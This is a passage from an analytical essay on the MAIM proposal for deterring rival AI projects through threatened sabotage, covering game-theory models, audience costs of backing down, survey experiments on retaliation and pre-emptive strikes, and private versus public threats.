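Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The threatening state could avoid this problem by targeting something other than the suspect project, but its rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary spying and add verification gradually. This could work, but false alarms would be most common in the early years, when voters were still deciding what they thought of the policy.

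### Sabotage that only delays

MIRI expects sabotage to slow an AI project without stopping it, because developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model and spread their computing across many sites. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI also mentions war games in which American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but didn't force either to stop.

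A threat to make a project fail is *deterrence by denial*. If denial is weak, a government may turn to *deterrence by punishment*, threatening to hurt the rival in other ways. That would be more dangerous, and the rival could make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review did not rule out a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would have to think hard before attacking even one American project.

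Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it carried on despite warnings and small attacks, it would also reveal its intentions, and other governments could then justify stronger measures. This slower kind of success would be politically awkward at home. A president who had ordered an attack could not tell voters that the danger was over, and would face the same decision, with the same risk of retaliation, when the project resumed.

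Others at RAND would drop the threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and repeats an earlier critique's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country wins. The two governments could therefore formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States hid, dispersed and protected its own and prepared the rest of the country for AI-related disasters. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

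Congress would probably fund protection more readily than sharing or MAIM, because the money would go to American contractors and defend American property. The promise not to attack would be harder to justify, since its supporters would have to explain why the United States had given up an option in return for a promise from China. If both countries protected their data centres well, neither could rely on the threat of sabotage.

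### Would Americans accept being the target?

The advantages that supporters could advertise all come from the threat the United States would make, but under MAIM it would also have to live with a threat from its rivals. American data centres would have to stay vulnerable, so officials might tell a company that wanted to reinforce its buildings that this would alarm Beijing. People in a remote county might learn that planners had chosen it for a data centre partly because an attack there would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that a hidden and heavily defended race would be more dangerous for everyone, including that county. They may be right, but few members of Congress would want to make that argument at a public meeting.

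If the threat worked as intended, the American government would hold back its own companies for fear of a Chinese attack, and China would not have to carry one out. AI Frontiers describes opposition to Chinese dominance in AI as a rare point of agreement between Democrats and Republicans, so a president who gave way could expect criticism from both. Wildeford and Delaney think that negotiating under a Chinese threat might look like giving in to blackmail, which could prevent a settlement even if the United States needed one. They also worry that anti-war feeling might push the country into a settlement it ought to refuse.

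Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, there is a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the third depends heavily on American politics. If the chance of the United States backing down were 30%, the combined chance would fall to about 13%.

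Delaney justifies the higher figure by arguing that the American public does not care much about achieving dominance through AI but would care a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. That seems right, although voters might not see the choice in those terms until very late. Delaney concedes that public opinion may not decide foreign policy in the short run, and that hawks might win the argument by describing restraint as submission.

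A government could avoid that word by saying that it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns, a possibility Delaney raises. Americans would probably find this explanation easiest to accept, and it might well be true. People who would reject a limit set in Beijing might accept the same limit from Washington, especially if Chinese firms had to observe it too. AI companies would still complain about lost income but would find it harder to call the policy a surrender.

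Some events would discredit the explanation. If a leak showed that the Chinese threat had come before the slowdown, the president would seem to have both given in and lied about it. If China had already damaged an American data centre, hardly anyone would believe that the slowdown was voluntary, and many voters might want retaliation instead. So the public would probably tolerate a government that slowed its own firms under a foreign threat, but only while the threat drew little public attention.

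### A game in which both sides choose sabotage

Even if both countries would be better off cooperating, they might end up sabotaging each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a single round of the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium, the outcome that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone, is mutual sabotage. With sabotage as the way to defect, a prisoner's dilemma ranks the outcomes for the United States as follows:

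| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | Second best | Worst |
| **United States sabotages** | Best | Third best |

China ranks the outcomes the same way, with the two countries' roles reversed. If China cooperates, sabotage gets the United States its best outcome instead of its second best, and if China chooses sabotage, doing the same gets the United States its third best instead of its worst. The United States therefore chooses sabotage either way, and so does China.

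Repeating the game usually helps, because a state that cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple example about nuclear weapons. Building them costs 1, and a state that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. Building alone is therefore worth 1, mutual restraint is worth 0, and mutual building is worth −1. Suppose that each state will respond to any cheating by building weapons in every later round. Restraint can then last if:

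*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

Here *T* is the payoff from cheating a cooperative rival, *R* the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff when both cheat, and *δ* the value of the next round relative to this one. In the nuclear example, restraint can last if each state values the next round at least half as much as this one. If the winner could take 10 instead of 2, *T* would rise to 9 and *δ* would have to be at least nine-tenths.

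Root's later games add "wonder weapons" from an AI breakthrough, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes competition fiercer. Wonder weapons fit the formula because they make cheating more rewarding. The effect of repeated rounds is more surprising, but it may occur because a breakthrough could end the contest and leave no later rounds in which to punish anyone.

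Root treats each country as a single player, but leaders also have to think about their own supporters. In the nuclear example, suppose voters punish a leader for cooperating with the enemy, which lowers the leader's payoff by 0.5. *R* falls to −0.5, and *δ* has to be at least three-quarters. If voters instead punish the leader by the same amount for getting into a damaging contest, *P* falls to −1.5, and *δ* only has to be at least two-fifths. A leader who cares little about what happens after the next election will also have a low *δ*.

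Shared dangers could change the result. In his last model, Root includes the growing risks of misuse, of AI systems behaving in ways their makers did not intend, and of dangerous systems spreading to more states or groups. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Both results could be correct under different payoffs. If cheating a cooperative rival would probably end in disaster for both, *R* is greater than *T*, and a state that expects its rival to cooperate has no reason to cheat. But it is harder to expect cooperation when the rival's leaders are promising their voters that they are ready for sabotage.

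## Do voters punish leaders who threaten and then back down?

A president who has threatened to sabotage a Chinese AI project may later decide that an attack would be foolish. If voters would punish the president for backing down, Beijing has more reason to believe the threat, but the president also has more reason to carry out a foolish attack. If voters would hardly care, the policy is easier to sustain at home but less credible abroad. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how much voters punish leaders who back down.

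### How a threat becomes hard to take back

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) describes a crisis as a public contest of endurance between two leaders who want the same prize. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or wait. If either attacks, the two sides go to war. If one backs down, the other takes the prize and incurs no audience cost, while the leader who backed down incurs one that grows as the confrontation goes on.

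Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, gives a simple version of the payoffs. Winning is worth *v*, war is worth −*w*, and backing down at time *t* is worth −*c* × *t*, where *c* is the rate at which the audience cost builds up. A leader prefers backing down to war only while:

*c* × *t* < *w*

Suppose the American president publicly demands that China shut down a project close to automating AI research, and threatens to disable the project's data centre if it refuses. A shutdown would be worth 100 to the president. A strike would be worth −40, allowing for its chance of success and for Chinese retaliation, so the president would not order one for its own sake. The audience cost of backing down rises by 5 a week.

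| Week of the confrontation | Value of backing down | Value of striking | President's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10 | −40 | Back down |
| 8 | −40 | −40 | Either |
| 12 | −60 | −40 | Strike |

By week 12, backing down has become the worse of the president's two bad choices, even though the Chinese project is no more dangerous than in week 2 and a strike is no more attractive. Chinese leaders who understand this have a reason to shut the project down before week 8, because after that the president will prefer to attack. Scholars use the term *tying hands* for making a threat believable by ensuring that backing down would hurt the leader who made it.

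If the Chinese leader's audience cost also rises by 5 a week, and war is also worth −40 to China, then by week 12 each leader would lose 60 by backing down and 40 by fighting, so they fight. Either could have given up the prize on the first day with no audience cost. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that war in Fearon's model happens only through this kind of "lock in", when backing down has become worse than fighting for both leaders.

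Neither leader stops in week 7 because neither knows how much the other fears a war, and a small chance of winning can justify waiting a little longer. The chance needed shrinks the longer a leader has held out. At the start, waiting another week risks a loss of 5 for a chance to gain 100, so it is worthwhile if the rival is at least about 5% likely to give way that week. By the end of week 7, when backing down would already mean a loss of 35, a chance of about 3.6% is enough.

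Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that military strength everyone can see has no direct effect once a crisis is under way. He therefore expected democracies, whose voters can remove a leader, to make more believable threats than autocracies.

Özyurt shows that a high audience cost can also be a disadvantage. Suppose some leaders will never back down, and nobody can be sure which ones. A leader with little to lose at home would normally give way early, so each week that this leader holds out, the rival thinks it more likely that the leader is stubborn. A leader with more to lose builds that reputation more slowly. In Özyurt's model this matters when the odds that a leader is stubborn exceed *v*/*w*. In the example *v*/*w* is 2.5, so each side would have to begin more than 71% sure that the other will never yield. If war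 would cost 400 instead of 40, the figure falls to 20%, and the president would need 80 weeks of public confrontation, instead of eight, before backing down became worse than fighting. A war with a nuclear power could easily cost that much relative to the prize, so domestic pressure may help an American president less against China than against a weak country.

The kind of sabotage the president threatens also matters. A cyberattack that quietly degrades a training run might bring the United States only 10 in expected retaliation, and the president would then prefer to attack after week 2. Beijing could believe that threat without thinking much about American voters. Audience costs matter more for threats that would otherwise be hard to believe, such as a missile strike on a data centre, and those are also the most dangerous threats to be unable to withdraw.

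High audience costs on both sides need not lead to war, though, because leaders who know they might be unable to back down may be more careful about entering a dispute.

### What survey experiments have found

Audience costs are hard to measure in real crises because leaders should foresee large costs and avoid bluffing. The leaders who do back down are therefore mostly those who expected little punishment. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco 2018) mentions that some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason.

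In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz used a survey experiment to test whether voters punish empty threats. Americans read about an invented foreign crisis and were randomly assigned to one of two versions. In one, the president stayed out of it. In the other, the president threatened to use force and then did not. The country stayed out of the fight in both, so the difference in approval should show the effect of the empty threat. Tomz found that the threat lowered approval substantially, an effect known as an audience cost. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, loss of credibility or general incompetence. The drop was larger if the president backed out after fighting had begun, but adding a show of force to a spoken threat made no clear difference.

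Tomz's comparison could not show whether a president would rather fight than back down, because that also depends on how voters react to the fighting. Trager and Vavreck therefore ran two large experiments, on representative samples of Americans, that covered every outcome of a simple crisis. The president could stay out, win a concession, back down, win a war or lose one. Approval was highest when the president won a concession. Backing down from a vague threat lowered approval less than backing down from a specific one. If the threat was specific enough, backing down could lower approval more than fighting a war without winning it, so the political incentives in the worked example are possible in principle.

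Trager and Vavreck contrast President George H. W. Bush's statement that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand" with President Kennedy's announcement during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy said on television that American forces would turn back any ship carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. If a ship had got through, everyone would have known that Kennedy had backed down, whereas Bush's statement left him more ways to back down without it being obvious.

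Voters disliked broken threats from presidents of either party, but judged wars differently depending on the president's party. Democratic presidents had higher approval than Republicans after lost wars, and Republicans did better after peaceful outcomes, especially among independent voters. When the opposition in Congress criticised the president's policy, a Democratic president could gain more approval by fighting a losing war than by staying out of the crisis. If this also applied to sabotage, a Democratic president under Republican attack for weakness on China would find it especially hard to drop a threat. But the respondents were judging wars and might react differently to a cyberattack that nobody saw.

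Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that the usual comparison, between leaders who back down and leaders who stay out, combines two kinds of disapproval. Voters may punish a leader for saying one thing and doing another (the *inconsistency cost*) or for making the threat at all (the *belligerence cost*). Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of voters approve of a president who stays out, 50% of one who threatens and follows through, and 40% of one who threatens and backs down. An experiment like Tomz's would measure an audience cost of 20 points, but 10 of those points would reflect disapproval of the threat itself, which the president would have faced even after carrying it out.

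Only the inconsistency cost gives a president who has made a threat a reason to carry it out. The president incurs the belligerence cost whether or not an attack follows, so it does not affect the choice between attacking and backing down. If inconsistency accounted for only half of the 5 points a week in the earlier example, the president would not prefer to strike until after week 16. But the belligerence cost does affect whether a policy of threats can last, because the president may incur it again each time the government renews the threat. It is probably highest among voters who generally dislike the use of force, while hawks mind inconsistency more.

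In trade disputes, voters seem to dislike the threat more than backing down. In *Trade Rage*, Casler and Clark (2021) had Americans read about a president who threatened tariffs against China, Canada or an unnamed country. Respondents punished the president for making the threat but generally supported backing down. Some voters might see a threat to an AI company's computers as more like a trade dispute than an invasion, and they might be relieved if the president dropped it. Their reaction would change quickly if they came to see AI as a weapon.

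Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz gave Americans a similar story about a president who threatened another country and did nothing, and found that the president lost much less support when he could point to new information that made backing down sensible. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, found that a president also loses support for breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict, but loses more for abandoning a threat. Part of the gap arose because the public treated new information differently in the two cases, so new information may not excuse every reversal equally well.

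Party loyalty does not seem to protect a leader who backs down. In *Is There a Trump Effect*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) tested whether Republicans would forgive Donald Trump for a flippant threat that he did not carry out. They punished him about as much as Democrats did. He lost less support if he explained that backing down was in America's interest, and almost any president could say that about avoiding a fight with China.

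Nomikos and Sambanis think that earlier experiments overestimated how much voters punish leaders for backing down. One of them explains in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) that voters care more about whether a leader seems competent than about the country's reputation. A president who calls off a strike because the target was harmless might therefore look sensible, or might look careless for not checking before making the threat.

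### What the other side expects

Voters' anger can make a threat credible only if the rival expects it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this in October 2025 with 1,404 Americans recruited online. The sample matched the population by age and gender. Respondents read about a dispute in 2035 over an American military base in Country B. Country A, a neighbour and rival of Country B, wanted the base removed. Country A was either a democracy or a dictatorship, and its leader either made no threat or threatened to remove the base by force. In every version, the United States kept the base and Country A did not attack.

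Respondents then guessed how Country A's own people would judge their leader. The share who expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The drop was 27.1 points for the democracy and 30.0 for the dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before respondents learned how the dispute ended, the threat had raised the share who thought an attack was likely, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship.

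These results suggest that ordinary people in a threatened country understand that backing down is embarrassing. They do not show how much support a leader would lose, since the respondents were guessing how foreigners would react. Takei and colleagues also did not try to separate inconsistency from belligerence, so some respondents may have assumed that Country A's people disliked the threat itself. Chinese leaders judging an American threat would also have intelligence reports and long experience of American politics, so they might reach a different conclusion from someone reading a short scenario online.

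The experiment casts doubt on the idea that democracy gives the United States an advantage in making threats. If the American public expects a dictator to be punished as much as a president for backing down, it may see Chinese threats as no less credible than American ones. Both governments could then find it hard to back down. How Chinese audiences actually behave is a separate question.

Threats can also make it harder for the other side to give way. *A Preference for War*, an article that Trager co-wrote, found that a leader's popularity is sometimes highest when the two sides divide the disputed prize equally. But if the foreign leader uses belligerent language, a compromise looks imposed by that leader, and leaders have more to gain politically from war. An American president who threatened sabotage on television might therefore make it politically harder for the Chinese leader to accept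 even a fair deal. A Chinese threat could create the same difficulty for a president who was already willing to slow American AI development.

### Few clear cases in the historical record

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises after 1945 and found very few signs of them. The best evidence would be a public that opposed military action before a threat and then punished its leader for not carrying the threat out, but they could not find a clear case of this.

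The Suez crisis came closest to a natural test. In October 1956, after Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal and Israel had invaded the Sinai, Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to withdraw their forces from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, then stopped within days when the United States threatened to cut off financial help to Britain.

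In September 1956, the British public opposed an ultimatum by 49% to 34%. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January 1957 for health reasons, though some hawkish Conservatives may also have pushed him. His party won a larger majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Guy Mollet, the head of the government, rose from 29% in July 1956 to 39% the following March. Critics mostly attacked the use of force or the secret plan with Israel, and hardly mentioned the gap between the ultimatum and what followed.

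Suez is an imperfect test, because Britain and France did use some force and could blame the Americans for making them stop. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed that the half-hearted operation had fulfilled the threat. This is fair, but being able to blame a powerful ally may have saved Eden from criticism that another leader would have faced.

Voters did punish President Jimmy Carter over the American hostages in Iran, but Snyder and Borghard think they did so because his policy seemed weak and was not working, rather than because he backed down from a threat. In December 1979, 76% of Americans approved of Carter's handling of the crisis, and most still opposed using force. By January, 58% thought he should have taken stronger action, several months before he threatened to use the military to get the hostages out. A rescue attempt then failed, Carter took no further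 military action, and he lost the 1980 election to the more hawkish Ronald Reagan. Voters would probably have been unhappy even if Carter had threatened nothing.

Snyder and Borghard also found that leaders seldom make threats that leave them no way out. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the leader did not already have. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be. To back down, they could say that the rival's action was not the kind they had meant, or that they had answered it with a milder response. The Reagan administration dropped a threat to Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there.

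Foreign leaders may also draw a different lesson from democracy than Fearon did, and possibly the wrong one. The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, saw film of a huge antiwar rally in London, which made Britain's threat look weaker to him, and he cancelled his plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argues that a democracy's threat is believable when the opposition party supports it, because the other side can see that the country is united. An American sabotage threat with strong support from both parties might therefore work even if the president didn't fear audience costs.

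Statistical studies once seemed to show that democracies win more of the crises in which they make threats. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser checked the two datasets that researchers used most often. In an extract in Washington Monthly's *Are Threats More Credible When They Come From Democracies* (2012), they say that most of the apparent democratic victories were not successful threats, and that many of the cases contain no relevant threat. Their criticism removes much of the evidence for a democratic advantage but does not prove that there is none.

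The experiments and the historical cases can be reconciled. Someone who reads in a survey that the president made a threat and broke it will almost certainly notice the contradiction. In real life, people hear about the threat from politicians who disagree over what the president meant, alongside news about prices and the next election. Voters may well dislike empty threats as much as the experiments suggest, but presidents are usually careful enough to avoid being caught making one.

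### Why an AI threat leaves so many excuses

A threat to stop China from automating AI research would be much less clear than Kennedy's threat to turn back ships. Reporters could see whether a ship had reached Cuba, but not whether a Chinese lab had fully automated its research. A president who decided not to attack would have most of the excuses that Snyder and Borghard list, and could say that the lab had not quite crossed the line, that it had given something up elsewhere, or that an export ban had already punished it.

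A president's most useful excuse would be new intelligence suggesting that the project is less advanced than analysts feared. This could often be true, since many alarms are likely to be false, and few voters could check. The finding by Levendusky and Horowitz suggests that many voters would accept the explanation. Reagan's retreat over Nicaragua is a close parallel, since the threat there also rested on a mistaken report.

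The worked example shows how much the excuse could weaken a threat. Suppose that in week 12 backing down costs the president 60 if voters reject the excuse and only 10 if they believe it, while a strike still costs 40. If *e* is the chance that they believe it, backing down has an expected cost of:

60 × (1 − *e*) + 10 × *e*

This is less than 40 whenever *e* is above 40%. A president who expects to convince voters more often than that would rather back down, even after 12 weeks of public threats. Chinese leaders can make the same calculation and might conclude that the threat's credibility depends on how badly the United States wants to stop the project, and that the president's speeches add little to it.

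Opposition politicians could make the excuse harder to use. Baum and Potter (2013), in *Looking for Audience Costs in All the Wrong Places*, argue that voters learn about a leader's foreign policy failures through opposition parties, which usually expose more of them in countries with more parties. The United States has only two large parties, but members of the congressional intelligence committees would probably see some of the evidence about a Chinese project. If one of them said publicly that the president had ignored a clear warning, the debate would be about the president's competence as well as consistency. A leaked assessment that contradicted the president would do even more damage.

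Voters would also judge the result. If a president called off an attack and nothing terrible happened, most people would probably forget the threat. If China later announced a system far ahead of any American one, voters would be furious, but they might be just as furious with a president who had never made a threat. They were furious with Carter for a policy that did not work. The president might also have left office by then. If either were true, the threat would have added little to the political damage from the failure.

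The weak penalty for backing down makes sabotage threats less politically risky for a government, but voters may still dislike them. Doves could punish the president for threatening a nuclear power, and repeating the threat to make it more convincing would give them another reason to do so. The trade experiment suggests that other voters might also prefer a president who made fewer threats. Surveys about threats over invasions, tariffs or military bases can't show how much voters would punish a president for threatening to sabotage AI, because people may not yet have firm opinions about sabotaging a computer system.

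A president could remove most of the excuses by naming a particular data centre and a date by which China must shut it down. Satellites could show whether it was still drawing power, and American voters would know whether the president had carried out the threat. Trager and Vavreck found this kind of specific commitment politically damaging to break. It would be more believable in Beijing, but also the easiest kind for a Chinese leader to see as a humiliation. If the analysts had chosen the wrong building, the president would have to admit the mistake in public or attack it anyway.

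## What voters demand after sabotage, and whether secrecy helps

If China sabotaged an American AI project, the president might learn of it weeks later, suspect China without being able to prove it, and have to decide whether to tell the public. Chinese leaders would face the same choice after an American attack. Voters can only demand revenge for an attack they know about, so the decision to disclose it could matter as much as the damage.

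### From a failed training run to a public accusation

Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and engineers could spend a long time looking for a software bug before anyone suspected a foreign government. An intruder may do no damage at first. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which considers a future crisis between the United States and China, warns that breaking into a network to spy on it looks much the same to the victim as breaking in to prepare an attack. Under MAIM, each country would constantly be spying on the other's AI projects. A company that found Chinese code in its data centre could not easily tell whether China was spying on the next training run or preparing to sabotage it.

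Investigators then have to work out who was responsible, and a government that knows the answer may still keep quiet. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, explain that publishing the evidence could draw attention to unfixed weaknesses, reveal how the government detects intruders, or stir up hawks at home. American and Chinese researchers wrote in a 2022 Carnegie Endowment report that their countries understood public attribution differently, and that this was increasingly harming relations.

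An attacker could refuse to comment even after a missile strike on a data centre, which nobody would mistake for a bug. Sukin and Hedgecock recall that Israel said nothing for more than a decade about its 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear facility.

The timing of an attack matters too. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that in calm periods cyber operations let rivals compete without armed force, because the operations are temporary, covert and nonlethal. In a tense period, the same operations can start a war. Sabotage of a project about to cross a red line would probably come in a tense period.

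### How strongly voters would want to hit back

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans care how an attack is carried out if the damage is the same. As they explain in Good Authority, they recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market. Each person read about a cyberattack, conventional airstrikes or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure in the United States, with varying consequences. Among those told the attack had killed thousands of Americans, 42% would retaliate with airstrikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one.

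Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 9/11, so a real one could change their minds. Even so, 42% is a large share to support airstrikes, and a president who preferred to do nothing would face pressure from them. An attack that only ruined a training run would kill nobody, so it might cause much less anger.

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied the type of attack, its damage, how soon the victim discovered it, and how sure the government was of the culprit. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack. It fell when discovery came late or the culprit was uncertain, for physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. So voters may be calmer about cyberattacks mainly because they are usually harder to trace. Hedgecock and Sukin mention earlier surveys in which deaths made people more willing to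 retaliate, so the importance of scale remains unsettled.

In an experiment by Ryan Shandler and colleagues, participants learned how sure the government was about who had attacked, and then chose whether to retaliate and against whom. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), Shandler concludes that voters "won't write a blank check" for retaliation. But he also told Georgia Tech that people who are 50% sure China is to blame lean more towards retaliation than people who are 50% sure England is. China would be the first suspect after an attack on an American AI lab, so many voters might support retaliation without much evidence.

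Real attacks also compete with other news. In the SolarWinds hack, intruders got into American government networks through a software supplier, but only 48% of Americans said they had seen some or a lot of news about it, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*. Of those who had, 39% supported answering with a cyberattack. Nearly everyone in a survey experiment reads about the attack, so experiments probably overstate how many voters would be angry enough to pressure a president.

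The people who plan the response may be more aggressive than voters. Sukin and Hedgecock gave 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a story about an attack in Somalia that left four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians dead or wounded. The story described either an armed attack or a cyberattack, carried out by the Iranian army, a group sponsored by Iran, or a group with no stated sponsor. After a cyberattack, 40.7% of cadets chose a response that escalated the conflict, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack.

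Of the cadets, 54% escalated when an Iranian-sponsored group had used cyber means, but only 9% did when the same group had used weapons. Part of that gap comes from the design, because there are fewer ways to escalate beyond an armed attack. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the results with random choice, which would have produced escalation rates of 43% in the cyber case and 29% in the weapons case.

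However, the cadets usually wanted limited retaliation. 27% wanted an armed attack on Iran if the Iranian army had attacked, but only 7% did if the attacker was a group with known ties to Iran, even though most of them thought those ties were strong. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that escalation is more likely but milder when an attacker can deny responsibility. Cadets are more hawkish than civilians, and China has nuclear weapons while Iran does not, so the percentages would not apply to a conflict over AI, but the pattern might. It would suggest a long exchange of small attacks on AI companies, which would test a government's patience more than one large attack would.

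### Would Americans support striking first?

Under MAIM, the United States might attack a project that had not yet hurt anyone, and voters' views on revenge are weak evidence of whether they would support that. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a more relevant survey, conducted in January 2023 with 1,046 Americans from an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. In the survey's scenario, Japan was in conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the US military was considering a strike on a factory that made weapons for Chinese or Russian warships.

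Respondents saw ten pairs of possible strikes. Each strike had a randomly chosen target country, weapon, chance of success (65% or 95%) and death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). This design, called a *conjoint experiment*, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters separately. The death toll mattered most. When deaths and effectiveness were equal, respondents preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons.

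This is good news for supporters of sabotage, since a munitions factory is not so different from a data centre. Respondents preferred cyberattacks to the alternatives, but on average they neither approved nor disapproved of cyber or conventional strikes. The scenario also began with an ally already in a conflict, which MAIM would not require. Americans were warier in a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey about the war in Ukraine. They seemed to regard an American cyberattack on Russia as about as serious as sending troops to Ukraine. Economic sanctions were more popular, with 68% support.

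A cyberattack may also satisfy voters who expect the president to act. Shandler (2026), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, asked people to judge a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. Respondents considered even a cyberattack with little practical effect forceful enough to fulfil an earlier threat. A president who regretted threatening a Chinese lab could therefore order a brief disruption and claim to have carried out the threat. This would make a public threat less likely to end in war, but China would soon notice that its project had barely slowed.

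The nearest recent case of a preventive attack is the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In AP-NORC polls (2026), the share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned that Iran's nuclear programme directly threatened the United States rose from 47% in February 2023 to 57% that November. It was 50% in July 2025, a few weeks after the strikes, and 48% in February 2026, about the same as three years earlier. The bombing does not seem to have reassured many people, and a president who hoped for credit for removing a danger might be disappointed.

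People can worry about a programme without wanting to bomb it, and many Americans doubted the president's judgement. In February 2026, 27% trusted Donald Trump a great deal or quite a bit to make the right decisions about using force abroad, while 56% trusted him only a little or not at all. Americans were about equally concerned about Iran's and China's nuclear programmes, but 61% called Iran an enemy and only 31% said the same of China. A president would therefore have to convince many people who do not see China as an enemy that attacking it was necessary.

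Few studies have directly tested opinion about a strike on an AI project. In one small pilot of 42 people from an online chat group, about half answered as if they were the American president. They read that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself, that China would soon give the system control of its military, and that the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike with all available capabilities. Of this group, 38% authorised the strike.

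That is about eight people, a group so small that chance alone could have moved the result by 20 points in either direction. The members were also probably much more interested in AI than most voters. The story left out reasons to hesitate that a real president would hear, such as an adviser's objections. In a later study by the same researcher, with about 40 Americans, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised a similar strike. Those groups were even smaller, but if a proper survey showed a similar party divide, a sabotage policy would have trouble surviving a change of government.

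Supporters of sabotage would find some attacks harder to defend than others. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes from three scenarios that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If the United States held the monopoly, a president would have to explain why a country already ahead needed to attack first.

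### Why a private threat can work

Audience costs are supposed to make a public threat believable. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, adds that the leader who receives the threat also has supporters, who can see whether that leader gives way. A private threat is therefore easier to obey, though it may be less believable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a dangerous project would do the Chinese leader 20 units of harm, and that American sabotage would do 60. If nobody else knows about the threat, the leader should stop the project when the chance that Washington would carry it out is above 20/60, or one in three. If the threat is public, stopping also looks like surrender, which adds another 30 units of harm and raises the threshold to 50/60, or about 83%. A private threat would therefore work if Beijing put the chance at 40%, while a public threat would fail even if publicity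 raised that estimate to 70%.

The private threat loses its advantage if Beijing hardly believes it. If Beijing saw only a 25% chance that the threat would be carried out, it would fail too. But the loss of credibility may be small. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with 1,203 Americans, found that both kinds of threat made people expect a country to stand firm, though public threats did so slightly more. In another experiment, making a threat public hardly changed how believable it was, but precise threats were more believable than vague ones. An American envoy could privately name the data centre and the date without forcing the Chinese leader to reply on television.

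### Keeping the attack itself quiet

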